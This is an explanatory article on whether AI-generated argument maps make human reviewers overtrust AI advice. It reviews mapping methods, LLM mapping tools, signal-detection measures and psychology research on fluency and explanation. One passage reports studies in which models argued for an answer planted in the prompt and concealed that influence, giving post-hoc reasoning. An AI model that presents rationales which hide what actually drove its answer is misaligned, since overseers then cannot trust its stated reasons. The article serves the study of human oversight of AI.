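# Whether argument maps make reviewers overtrust AI advice

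## What an argument map shows, and how an AI system draws one

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning. It shows claims, usually as short sentences in boxes, connected by lines or arrows that mark one claim as a reason for another or an objection to it. The main conclusion is at one end, and a reader can trace the lines back from it to the claims that support or oppose it. Lawyers, philosophers and teachers of critical thinking have long drawn these maps by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now draw them too, so an AI system can provide a map of its reasons along with its advice.

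It is unclear whether argument maps help reviewers assess AI advice. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, argue that the faults of a bad map are easy to see, while dense prose can give readers an "impressionistic sense of rigor". But boxes and arrows could also make a weak argument look orderly, so that reviewers trust it too much and don't look for what it leaves out. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested maps against plain text with 204 people and found that maps helped with verbal puzzles but hurt with visual ones.

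### The parts of a map

In this invented example, the director of a national institute that tests AI models must decide whether to publish its evaluation method, which is a set of tests and scoring rules. An AI adviser recommends publishing it and draws its reasons as a map with six claims. Each claim has a number beside it, also invented, giving the probability that the claim is true.

| Claim | Place on the map | Probability |
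|---|---|---|
| The institute should publish its evaluation method | Conclusion | |
| Publication will improve the method | Reason for the conclusion | |
| Outsiders will check the method | Premise for "publication will improve the method" | 0.9 |
| Outsiders will find flaws that the institute missed | Premise for "publication will improve the method" | 0.8 |
| The institute can fix the flaws in time | Premise for "publication will improve the method" | 0.6 |
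| Publication will win foreign cooperation | Separate reason for the conclusion | 0.3 |

"Publication will improve the method" follows from the three premises beneath it and is also a reason to publish. Mappers call such a claim an intermediate conclusion, and a long argument may have several layers of them.

The three premises beneath it are linked, meaning they support the claim only together. If outsiders check the method and find flaws but the institute cannot fix them in time, the method does not improve, even though the other two premises are true. All three together cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, at 0.6. Foreign cooperation and a better method are convergent reasons to publish, meaning each supports publishing on its own. Foreign cooperation, for example, would be a reason to publish even if the method stayed the same.

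A quick test for whether premises are linked is to cross one out and see whether the others still support the conclusion. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, by Reed, Walton and Macagno, gives two examples from the logician James Freeman. "Socrates is human" does nothing to show that Socrates is mortal until someone adds that all humans are mortal, so those premises are linked. Freeman's other example calls Socrates a great man because he pondered the meaning of life and because he died bravely. These are separate grounds, since each supports the conclusion without the other.

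Davies and his co-authors teach a "Golden Rule" that every argument has at least two premises working together, even if the speaker states only one. The adviser's map is unfinished by that rule. Foreign cooperation is a reason to publish only if the institute has some use for it. The step from "publication will improve the method" to "the institute should publish" also needs the premise that publication does no damage that outweighs the improvement. The first missing premise is too obvious to say aloud, but the argument depends a good deal on the one about damage.

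An objection can target an argument's premise or its inference. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses the argument that the lawn is wet, therefore it rained. Someone may reply that the lawn isn't wet, which denies the premise, or that the sprinkler ran overnight, which accepts the premise but challenges the inference. Either reply is a defeater, an objection that undermines a claim or an inference if it holds.

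The adviser's map contains no objections, though there is a serious one. Once the tests are public, developers could train their models to pass them, and high scores would then be weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. This is an omission, a relevant consideration that is missing from the map. A mapper could draw it as an objection to "publication will improve the method" or to the step from there to the recommendation. Either way, it doesn't challenge the four premises with numbers. Outsiders may find flaws in the method, the institute may fix them, and foreign partners may be pleased, but publication may still be a mistake. A director could therefore check every box carefully and still miss the objection.

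### Where the technique comes from

Reed and his co-authors trace the idea to Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop, who printed a tree of premises in his *Elements of Logic* in the early nineteenth century, but it did not catch on. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, proposed a much more elaborate scheme for sorting the evidence at a trial. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of his chart of a murder case, with squares for testimony, circles for other facts, and arrows that lead up from the evidence to the claim that the accused man wanted revenge. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin examined the step that an arrow represents. If we learn that a man was born in Bermuda and conclude that he is presumably British, something must entitle us to take that step, in this case a law about nationality. Toulmin called this the warrant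 and gave it its own place in the diagram. Software later made mapping easier. Van Gelder, in *Software*, lists programs he helped to develop, including Reason! (1998), Reason!Able (2000) and Rationale (2006). Davies and his co-authors use Rationale in their teaching, and warn that mapping software does not check what students type into the boxes. It does not check the lines between boxes either. A line shows that somebody took one claim to support another, but the support may be poor.

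### How a language model draws a map

A model can map many things besides its own advice. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes software agents that map a student's draft as the student writes it. When the AI system is the adviser, the map is made from its rationale, the reasons it gives for an answer. Wang and her co-authors published the prompts for their mapping program, also called Graphionale, so readers can follow the procedure step by step.

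GPT-5.4 was given a question and an answer, and asked for an argument map leading to that answer. Each node had to contain exactly one claim, written as a complete sentence. A chain such as "A, so B, therefore C" had to be split into separate nodes connected by edges. The model labelled each node as a premise, a sub-conclusion or the conclusion, and each edge as support or objection. It also had to use as few nodes as possible, leaving out any that could be removed without losing a logical step.

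A further prompt had the model shorten each sentence to a subject, a predicate and an object of a few words each or, where that wasn't possible, to a label of at most six words. The reader sees this short form, can hover over a node to read the full sentence, and can open or close deeper branches. The researchers chose this design because ten people who tried an earlier, rougher version complained that boxes full of sentences felt like reading the text again and that big diagrams were exhausting to drag around.

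Shortening a claim can hide the words most open to doubt. "The institute can fix the flaws in time" might become "institute – fixes – flaws", and a reader would then have to hover to see "can" and "in time". Some of the ten testers had also wanted to see at a glance how strong each piece of reasoning was, but the format that the model filled in has no field for strength. An edge is either support or objection, so a premise at 0.9 would look just like one at 0.3.

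Graphionale also doesn't mark linked premises. Its prompt instructs the model to give each premise its own edge. The institute's three premises would appear as three arrows into "publication will improve the method", just as three independent reasons would. A director who doubted that the institute could fix flaws in time might well think the other two premises still supported the claim, even though linked premises support a claim only together. According to Goodwin, Wigmore did the opposite and drew every group of premises as linked.

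Other programs do have the model tell the two apart. Pirozelli and his co-authors start from a finished text and break the job into about a dozen steps. The model picks out the claims, merges those that repeat each other, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. It finds the main conclusion, then looks for whatever supports or attacks it, then whatever supports or attacks those claims, and so on. Later steps sort premises into linked and convergent, join linked ones at a small empty node, and add premises the text leaves unstated. The program can also delete a direct edge where a longer path already connects the same claims.

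On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the program found the right main conclusion 92.5 percent of the time. It got about 81 percent of the links between claims right, counting only arguments where its map and the textbook's had at least two claims in common. Two judges rated its sorting of linked and convergent premises at 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 3. The program did much worse on student essays, scoring 0.41 out of 100 for finding links, largely because the test required it to mark exactly the same stretches of text as human annotators. When the researchers supplied the claims, the score rose to about 23, which is still poor. These figures come from GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may do better. A problem that is harder to fix is that the same text produced noticeably different maps from one run to the next, so a reviewer who receives a single map sees only one of several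 that the model might have drawn.

Some designs let a person decide what goes on the map. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts claims, evidence and warrants from a set of documents. The model can also propose additions to the user's working map, but they enter it only when the user accepts them. In one worked example, a redesigned cancer drug had good results in mice. The argument that it would help patients depended on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people. None of the source papers stated this warrant, and the system marked it as inferred. Showing a reviewer an unstated step like this is about the best a map can do.

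### A map drawn after the answer

An argument map drawn by a language model doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its advice, though it is easy to read it that way. Wigmore, by contrast, hoped his charts would make plain "the entirety and details of our actual mental process".

Graphionale gives the model the answer before it draws the map, so the model will map a wrong answer as readily as a right one. To check the program, the researchers had it produce 180 maps, 60 of them for deliberately wrong answers. Two coders found structural faults, all of them surplus edges, in only five of the 180. Of the 60 maps for wrong answers, half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 43 percent contained false or invented evidence, and 17 percent left out an important constraint. The maps for right answers had almost no such faults. A careful reader could find these faults in a map's content,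 but not by judging how tidy the diagram looked.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the written steps may not be what produced the answer. This is usually called *post-hoc* reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, a simple statistical probe can predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the model has written any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually chose the planted answer and argued for it, and almost never mentioned that the hint had influenced them, though they would often have answered differently without it. Some of this evidence comes from models as old as GPT-3.5, and none of it shows that stated reasons never affect the answer. Still,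 an argument map drawn from written reasoning would omit any influence that the reasoning doesn't mention.

To some extent, it doesn't matter to the director whether the model thought of its argument after choosing its advice, because such an argument can still be sound if its premises and inferences are good. But a model that starts from "publish" and looks for reasons to publish seems less likely to notice the danger that developers will train to the tests. The director also learns less from such an argument about how far to trust the adviser next time.

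### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated reliance

Suppose the institute publishes the tests, and within a year developers have trained their models on them until the scores mean very little. The advice was wrong, and a director who accepted it showed overreliance, which is accepting AI advice that is wrong. Suppose instead that the institute can write new test questions faster than developers can train for them. Then the advice is right, and a director who rejects it, perhaps because the 0.3 for foreign cooperation looks weak, shows underreliance, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. Calibrated reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Some researchers, including Wang and her co-authors, use the terms over-trust, under-trust and appropriate trust.

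A reviewer may get one decision right by luck or for a silly reason, so experimenters count over many decisions. Wang and her co-authors measure over-trust as the share of wrong answers that people follow, and under-trust as the share of right answers that people reject. Judging a map requires both numbers. A director who refuses everything the adviser proposes will never over-trust it, but will get no use out of it. If maps made people more suspicious of all advice, over-trust would fall and under-trust would rise, and a study that reported only over-trust would make the maps look better than they are.

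This kind of counting requires knowing which answers are right. Wang and her co-authors could use logic puzzles and visual patterns with known solutions, but when a director has to decide whether a testing institute should publish its method, no one yet knows the right answer.

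## What illusory rigor means, and what would count as evidence for it

Suppose the director of the testing institute reads the adviser's case for publishing as a paragraph and thinks publishing is about 60 percent likely to be right. The adviser then draws the same case as a map, with no new reasons, and the director's estimate rises to 75 percent. One possible explanation is illusory rigor, in which an argument's orderly form raises confidence beyond what its content warrants.

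Under that definition, the map's form has to cause the rise in confidence, so that the same content in a plainer form would have left the director less confident. The rise also has to exceed what the reasons justify. If 75 percent is about right and the paragraph was just hard to follow, the map helped the director judge the case more accurately. Nobody can say exactly how much confidence the case for publishing deserves, so illusory rigor is hard to diagnose from one map. The evidence for it would be a rise in confidence, across many maps, that is about as large for bad arguments as for good ones.

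### Other reasons for a rise in confidence

The director may simply have understood the argument better. Perhaps the paragraph left it unclear whether foreign cooperation depends on fixing the flaws in the method. The map shows that it doesn't, so a doubt about fixing the flaws no longer counts against the whole case, and more confidence is justified. Unlike illusory rigor, which only raises confidence, better understanding can also lower it, for instance if the director notices that "publication will improve the method" needs all three of its premises to be true.

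Another possibility is persuasion by content, where the reasons themselves convince the director and would have done so in any format. This can still mislead the director, because false claims can come with convincing reasons. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether language models persuade people better when they argue for true claims, and found an advantage for true claims only where people were already confident of their view.

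Automation bias is deference to a machine regardless of what it shows. In the European Union's AI Act, the term means overtrust in AI outputs and, as Langer, Lazar and Baum explain, human overseers are expected to stay aware of their own tendency towards it. A director with this bias would have accepted the word "publish" on its own. Experimenters can check for the bias by giving some people the recommendation without any reasons, or by telling some that a person drew the map.

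Finally, the director may have mistaken a valid argument for a sound one. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Every published method improves, this method will be published, so it will improve" is valid, but it gives no reason to expect improvement if the first premise is false. A reviewer makes this mistake by checking that each arrow is a valid step but forgetting to check whether the claims in the boxes are true. People make it with prose too, though a diagram full of arrows might encourage it.

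People also make the reverse mistake and call an argument valid because they like its conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives this example: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow things other than flowers to have petals. A director who already wants to publish could likewise approve a poor map, even an untidy one.

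### The argument that maps mislead, and its rival

The case for expecting illusory rigor has four premises:

1. A map looks orderly whatever it contains.
2. Reviewers take the order as a sign of careful reasoning.
3. They judge what is on the map and neglect what is missing from it.
4. The map does not make them better at finding errors.

If all four hold, we should expect reviewers to accept more bad advice with a map than without one.

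The first premise is almost certainly true of maps drawn by language models, since Graphionale's maps for wrong answers were about as tidy as its maps for right ones. The second premise is psychological. It is related to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do, but it needs separate evidence.

Research on reasoning shown as ordinary text gives the third premise some support. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, yet they agreed with it 81.7 percent of the time when they saw its reasoning and 77.3 percent when they didn't. Unlike those participants, a director who has never thought of developers training their models to pass the tests doesn't know what is missing.

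The argument depends most on its fourth premise, because a map that made reviewers slightly too trusting but much better at spotting errors would still be worth having.

The rival hypothesis denies the fourth premise and holds that a map exposes errors by making each step checkable. In prose, readers have to work out which sentence supports which, and they can miss a weak step. A map puts each claim next to the reasons for it. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, defend this view for AI advice. They argue that we can't observe how other people's brains reach a conclusion either, so society asks people for arguments that others can verify. Their software turns a model's text into an argument graph and flags claims that contradict a list of known facts. They measured how accurately it extracts claims and classifies the relations between them, but did not test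 whether human reviewers catch more errors with the graph.

This hypothesis does not extend easily to omissions, because reviewers can only check steps that the map shows. A map could make reviewers better at finding false premises and worse at noticing missing ones, and an experiment with only one kind of error would detect only one of these effects.

### The decisive test

To decide between the hypotheses, an experimenter needs to present the same content with and without the map, using both advice known to be sound and advice known to be unsound. The experimenter randomly assigns reviewers to see the map or not, and each reviewer then accepts or rejects the advice.

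Wang and colleagues come close to this design. They derived the text and the graph from the same map, and five of their 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer. But their text had headings and bullet points, so both groups saw an orderly presentation, which may have hidden part of any effect of order. The claims were also shorter in the graph, so the two groups may not have read the same words.

Suppose an experimenter runs the test with 100 sound and 100 unsound pieces of advice. Reviewers who read plain text accept 80 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound ones. The table compares these results with two possible results for reviewers who read maps. All the numbers are invented.

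| Reviewers | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 200 | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text readers | 80 | 50 | 130 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Map readers, readier to accept | 90 | 65 | 125 | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| Map readers, better at discriminating | 90 | 35 | 155 | 1.67 | −0.45 |

If map readers accept 90 pieces of sound advice and 65 pieces of unsound advice, they have mostly become more willing to accept any advice, as illusory rigor predicts. If they accept 90 and 35, they have become better at telling good advice from bad, as the rival explanation predicts. An experiment with only sound advice would find 90 in both cases, so it could not show which explanation was right.

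The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study people who check AI outputs for errors. In this theory, each piece of advice strikes a reviewer as more or less convincing. Sound advice is more convincing on average than unsound advice, but the two kinds overlap, so the reviewer picks a cut-off and accepts everything above it. Sensitivity is how far apart the two kinds seem to the reviewer, and the response criterion is where the reviewer puts the cut-off.

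If H is the share of sound advice that reviewers accept and F is the share of unsound advice they accept, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. For the text readers, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and c is −½ × 0.84 = −0.42. A d′ of zero means reviewers can't tell sound advice from unsound, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

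In the first result for maps, sensitivity hardly changes, while the criterion drops from −0.42 to −0.83. In the second, sensitivity doubles and the criterion stays about the same. Subtracting the acceptance rates would be misleading, because gaps tend to shrink as acceptance gets close to 100 percent. In the first result, the gap between sound and unsound advice shrinks from 30 points to 25, which looks like worse discrimination. In research on reasoning, for example, many psychologists had concluded from raw acceptance rates that people judge validity better when a conclusion is unbelievable. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with signal detection methods and found no such difference overall, though it may exist for some people. They also found that the simple version of the theory, which gives both bell curves the same width, fitted the data well enough.

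Explanations can change how often people accept both right and wrong AI answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people hard exam problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60 percent of the right ones and 54 percent of the wrong ones. With a written explanation arguing for the answer, people accepted 74 percent of the right ones and 58 percent of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against the answer, the figures were 68 and 47 percent.

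Palod and his co-authors call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. That seems too strong, since acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and only four for wrong ones. By the formulas above, people became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.16 to 0.44) and also readier to accept answers (c fell from −0.18 to −0.42). But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of four or seven points could easily be chance.

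An experiment with too little sound advice can go wrong in the opposite direction. The online Bad News Game is meant to teach people to spot false posts on social media. An early study found that players came to believe false tweets less, but it tested 18 false tweets and only three true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the study with 353 students and more true tweets. Belief in the false tweets fell again, but belief in the true ones fell almost as much, so the players had become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a later study with Indian headlines, also found no such improvement.

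### Why ratings of trust and preference are not enough

Asking reviewers how much they trust the advice or which format they prefer would be easier, but their answers would not show whether a map creates illusory rigor. Trust might rise because the map looks careful, or because reviewers checked each step and found nothing wrong. A fall in trust is also ambiguous, since a map that exposes errors should make people trust a bad adviser less.

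Ratings also depend on more than the quality of the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed.

People's preference for a format is no better a guide. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for errors in reasoning laid out in six formats. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, people wrongly reported errors in 19 percent of correct traces, compared with 8 percent for plain step-by-step text. Wang and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with whichever format served them worse.

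Ratings can still help test the second premise, that reviewers take order as a sign of care. An experimenter could ask reviewers how carefully the adviser had reasoned and check whether their ratings are higher when they see a map. But these ratings can't show whether reviewers then accept more bad advice.

### When the adviser is nearly always right

A highly accurate adviser makes this harder to study. Suppose the adviser is right 98 percent of the time and each reviewer judges 20 pieces of advice. Most reviewers will never see an error, and a study will need 250 reviewers to collect 100 judgments of unsound advice.

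Overall accuracy also becomes a poor measure. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice from this adviser, 980 are sound and 20 unsound. At the acceptance rates in the table, text readers would decide correctly 794 times and accept 10 unsound pieces. Map readers who had only become more willing to accept advice would decide correctly 889 times and accept 13 unsound pieces. The map would seem to help a lot, though reviewers were hardly better at telling sound advice from unsound.

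*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, accepting its advice more readily can improve their decisions, even if they are poor at telling its good advice from its bad. In ten datasets where the AI was right 77 percent of the time on average, people who disagreed with it adopted its advice in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right and in 20 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Many of them would have done better to trust it more. Whether greater trust is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra errors from accepting wrong advice would do. Publishing a test that developers can train on is also difficult to undo.

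Experimenters usually make up for the shortage of errors by adding more. Half of the answers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues were wrong, as were a third of those in Graphionale's. But people who often see errors have a reason to stay alert. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that when a machine is usually right, an error may leave no obvious trace, so nothing prompts the user to review it. Reviewers in these experiments may therefore be more careful than a director whose adviser has been right for months.

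## Whether an orderly appearance raises confidence

The case for illusory rigor depends on reviewers taking a map's order as a sign of careful reasoning. Psychologists have tested similar ideas using fonts, aptitude tests, jargon, charts and uninformative explanations. One of the most famous results did not replicate. Others look more reliable, but tidiness doesn't always seem to be the cause.

### Ease of reading

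Fluency is the ease with which people read or understand something. The psychologist Adam Alter calls information fluent when it takes very little effort to process, often because it is already familiar, and disfluent when it takes a lot. The usual account of how fluency affects judgment is that readers who find a passage easy to take in attribute that feeling to the content without noticing where it came from. A familiar claim should therefore seem truer than an unfamiliar one, and an argument should seem better when it is laid out clearly.

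Beliefs about ease can have a similar effect, even when nothing is easier. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers persuaded people that the colour of a word affected how easily they took it in. Colour then influenced how well people expected to remember the words, but not what they recalled. A director might likewise trust a map because it is easy to read or, even if it is hard to read, because they believe that people who draw diagrams think carefully.

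### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease makes people less critical, difficulty might make them more careful. Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Students who read the problems in a normal font solved 1.90 on average, and those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. The researchers proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

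*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. Given the uncertainty around that difference, the hard-to-read font could have raised the average by at most about 0.05 of a problem. None of the 16 replications found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font.

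The original result came entirely from one problem, about machines that make widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the hard font. But about half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students could solve it, so the normal-font group probably did badly by chance. Some of the original researchers later proposed that hard fonts help only able people. Meyer and colleagues tested this using intelligence tests and exam scores and found no evidence for it. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit either, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

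People took slightly longer over the hard font, about 53 seconds compared with 50, but one replication team found no evidence that it made them less confident in their answers. So there is little reason to make a map ugly in the hope that reviewers will think harder about it. These experiments remove the fluency account's best-known support for the idea that easy reading stops people from thinking carefully. They don't refute the whole account, because they measured how well people solved problems, and a clear layout could still make someone else's claim seem truer.

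### Evidence that agrees with itself

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argued that people feel confident in a prediction when the evidence for it is consistent. For example, people are more confident that a student will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C. Consistency can be a poor guide, though, since two pieces of evidence may agree only because they measure the same thing.

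To test this, they asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They said that all the tests were equally good at predicting grades, but that the two tests in one pair were highly correlated and the two in the other were uncorrelated. The uncorrelated pair is the better guide. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best prediction from both has a correlation with grades of

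R = r √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome being predicted. If the tests are uncorrelated with each other, the two together have a correlation of about 0.57 with the outcome. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, that figure is only 0.42, hardly better than one test alone, because the second test mostly repeats the first. Yet people were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair. Kahneman and Tversky called such confidence in fallible judgments the illusion of validity. They added that it often persists even when people know their judgments are fallible, as when an interviewer feels sure about a candidate despite knowing that interviews predict performance badly.

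A language model that draws a map for an answer it already has will tend to produce claims that agree with each other. The map in the institute example lists two reasons to publish separately, a better method and foreign cooperation. If outsiders take no interest in the method, nobody will check it or offer to cooperate, so both reasons fail together. A director who counts them as independent will be too confident, much like the people with the correlated tests.

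But the same two reasons would be just as consistent in prose. Kahneman and Tversky varied how consistent the evidence was, not how it was laid out. A map would strengthen the illusion only if drawing the reasons as separate boxes made them look more independent than they do in a paragraph. That seems plausible, but it would need to be tested separately.

### Thinking one understands

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people overrate their understanding of how things work. Gaviria and Corredor describe the study's procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing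 the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. In two of the studies the effect was moderately large, at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. The overestimate was most robust where people could see a mechanism at work. Later researchers found the same illusion in children, in experts, and in people's understanding of policy proposals, so the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the font effect.

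The cause of the illusion is less clear. Gaviria and Corredor expected a demanding memory task and time pressure to strengthen the link between the illusion and topics that people feel they ought to know about. In their experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in national history. Neither the extra load nor the pressure to seem knowledgeable had a direct effect. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests instead that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it.

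A director could have a similar illusion about the claim "the institute can fix the flaws in time". The claim is easy to understand and has a sensible place on the map, but the director may not know who would rewrite the test questions, how long that would take, or whether old and new scores would still be comparable. The map might make the process seem more familiar than it is. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one, and it mentions AI as one such source.

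This is not enough to show that people trust tidy advice. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their own understanding, whereas illusory rigor concerns what people think of an argument. A director could feel well informed about the case for publishing and still reject it.

### Explanations that explain nothing

Kahneman and Tversky also showed that a description with no relevant information can make people ignore figures that matter. They told people that a panel had described 100 men, 70 of them engineers and 30 lawyers, and asked how likely it was that particular men were engineers. One description was of Dick, a married man of high ability whose colleagues like him, which reveals nothing about his profession. People typically answered 50 percent for Dick. When the same people were later asked about a man picked at random, with no description, they correctly answered 70 percent. Another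 group, told that only 30 of the men were engineers, also answered 50 percent for Dick.

An explanation can also sway people without giving them any information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed if given no reason, and 94 percent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a copier could say. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, by analogy with a placebo pill.

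Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a nutrition app. The mother wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw real explanations of the calculation and of how certain the system was.

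| Explanation | Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in stated trust is striking, but the difference in choices is weaker evidence. With groups this small, a gap of four salads to none would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The placebic explanation of the recommendations also had some content, since it included a claim that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim, which the group without explanations never saw. Salad was also not clearly wrong, since the mother had asked to avoid it only if doing so didn't affect her weight loss too much.

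Other experiments point the opposite way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people an AI's prediction and asked them to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. An explanation may have to look reasonable to reassure people, and one they recognise as bad may make them trust the AI less.

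### Jargon in place of reasons

Scientific jargon can also make an empty explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations they used were circular and only restated what they were supposed to explain. One explained why some candy sparks when crushed by saying, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added that "charged leptons collide", which means nothing to most readers.

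Cruz and Lombrozo found that adding jargon to circular explanations made readers rate them about 0.7 points more satisfying, on ratings that averaged around 3. The effect appeared even with invented words like "dryholysis". Readers noticed the gap in a circular explanation when it was written in plain words, but assumed that jargon filled it. Complete explanations, which spelled out each step from cause to effect, were no more satisfying when jargon was added, and less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words.

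This result is hard to explain by fluency, because readers found the circular explanations more satisfying with jargon even though it made them no easier to understand and, in one version, made them harder. A general respect for experts doesn't explain it well either. Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying.

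An arrow on a map could work the same way. The adviser's map never states the premise that the damage from publication would not outweigh the improvement. A director might see the arrow leading to "the institute should publish" and assume that the adviser has addressed the possible damage. If so, maps would raise confidence most where the argument is weakest. But the word "therefore" might have the same effect in a paragraph, so an experimenter would still have to compare maps with paragraphs.

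### Charts that look scientific

In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) reported that people were more likely to believe a drug was effective when a trivial-looking chart accompanied the text. They proposed that this happens because people associate charts with science. If so, the boxes and arrows of an argument map might also lend authority to AI advice.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, could not reproduce the effect. In four experiments with 623 people on two crowdsourcing platforms, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. They also tested another explanation of the original finding, that the chart had helped people judge how well the drug worked. Charts seemed to improve understanding, and the improvement, though probably very small, was clearly larger than any effect on persuasion.

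Dragicevic and Jansen allow that the original effect might appear under specific conditions. Still, their experiments are the most relevant of these to argument maps, because they added a diagram to a text and measured belief. Their results are evidence against the simplest version of illusory rigor, in which people trust a claim more just because it comes with a diagram.

### Applying the findings to maps

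Fluency could lead maps to raise or lower confidence, since a map can be easier or harder to read than prose. A map with six short claims may be easier to read than a dense paragraph, but one with 60 may be much harder, and some people who tried an early version of Graphionale found big diagrams exhausting. If confidence depends on ease of reading, a map like that should make reviewers less confident. An experimenter who wants to attribute a rise in confidence to fluency therefore has to measure how easily people read the map.

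The findings on consistent evidence and on jargon are more useful here. People can be more confident when pieces of evidence agree, even if they agree only because they come from the same source, and they can mistake unfamiliar words for the reasons an explanation lacks. Both effects can occur even when a map is hard to read, and both would do the most harm when the argument is poor. But the jargon experiments measured satisfaction, and a director who finds an explanation more satisfying won't necessarily accept more bad advice.

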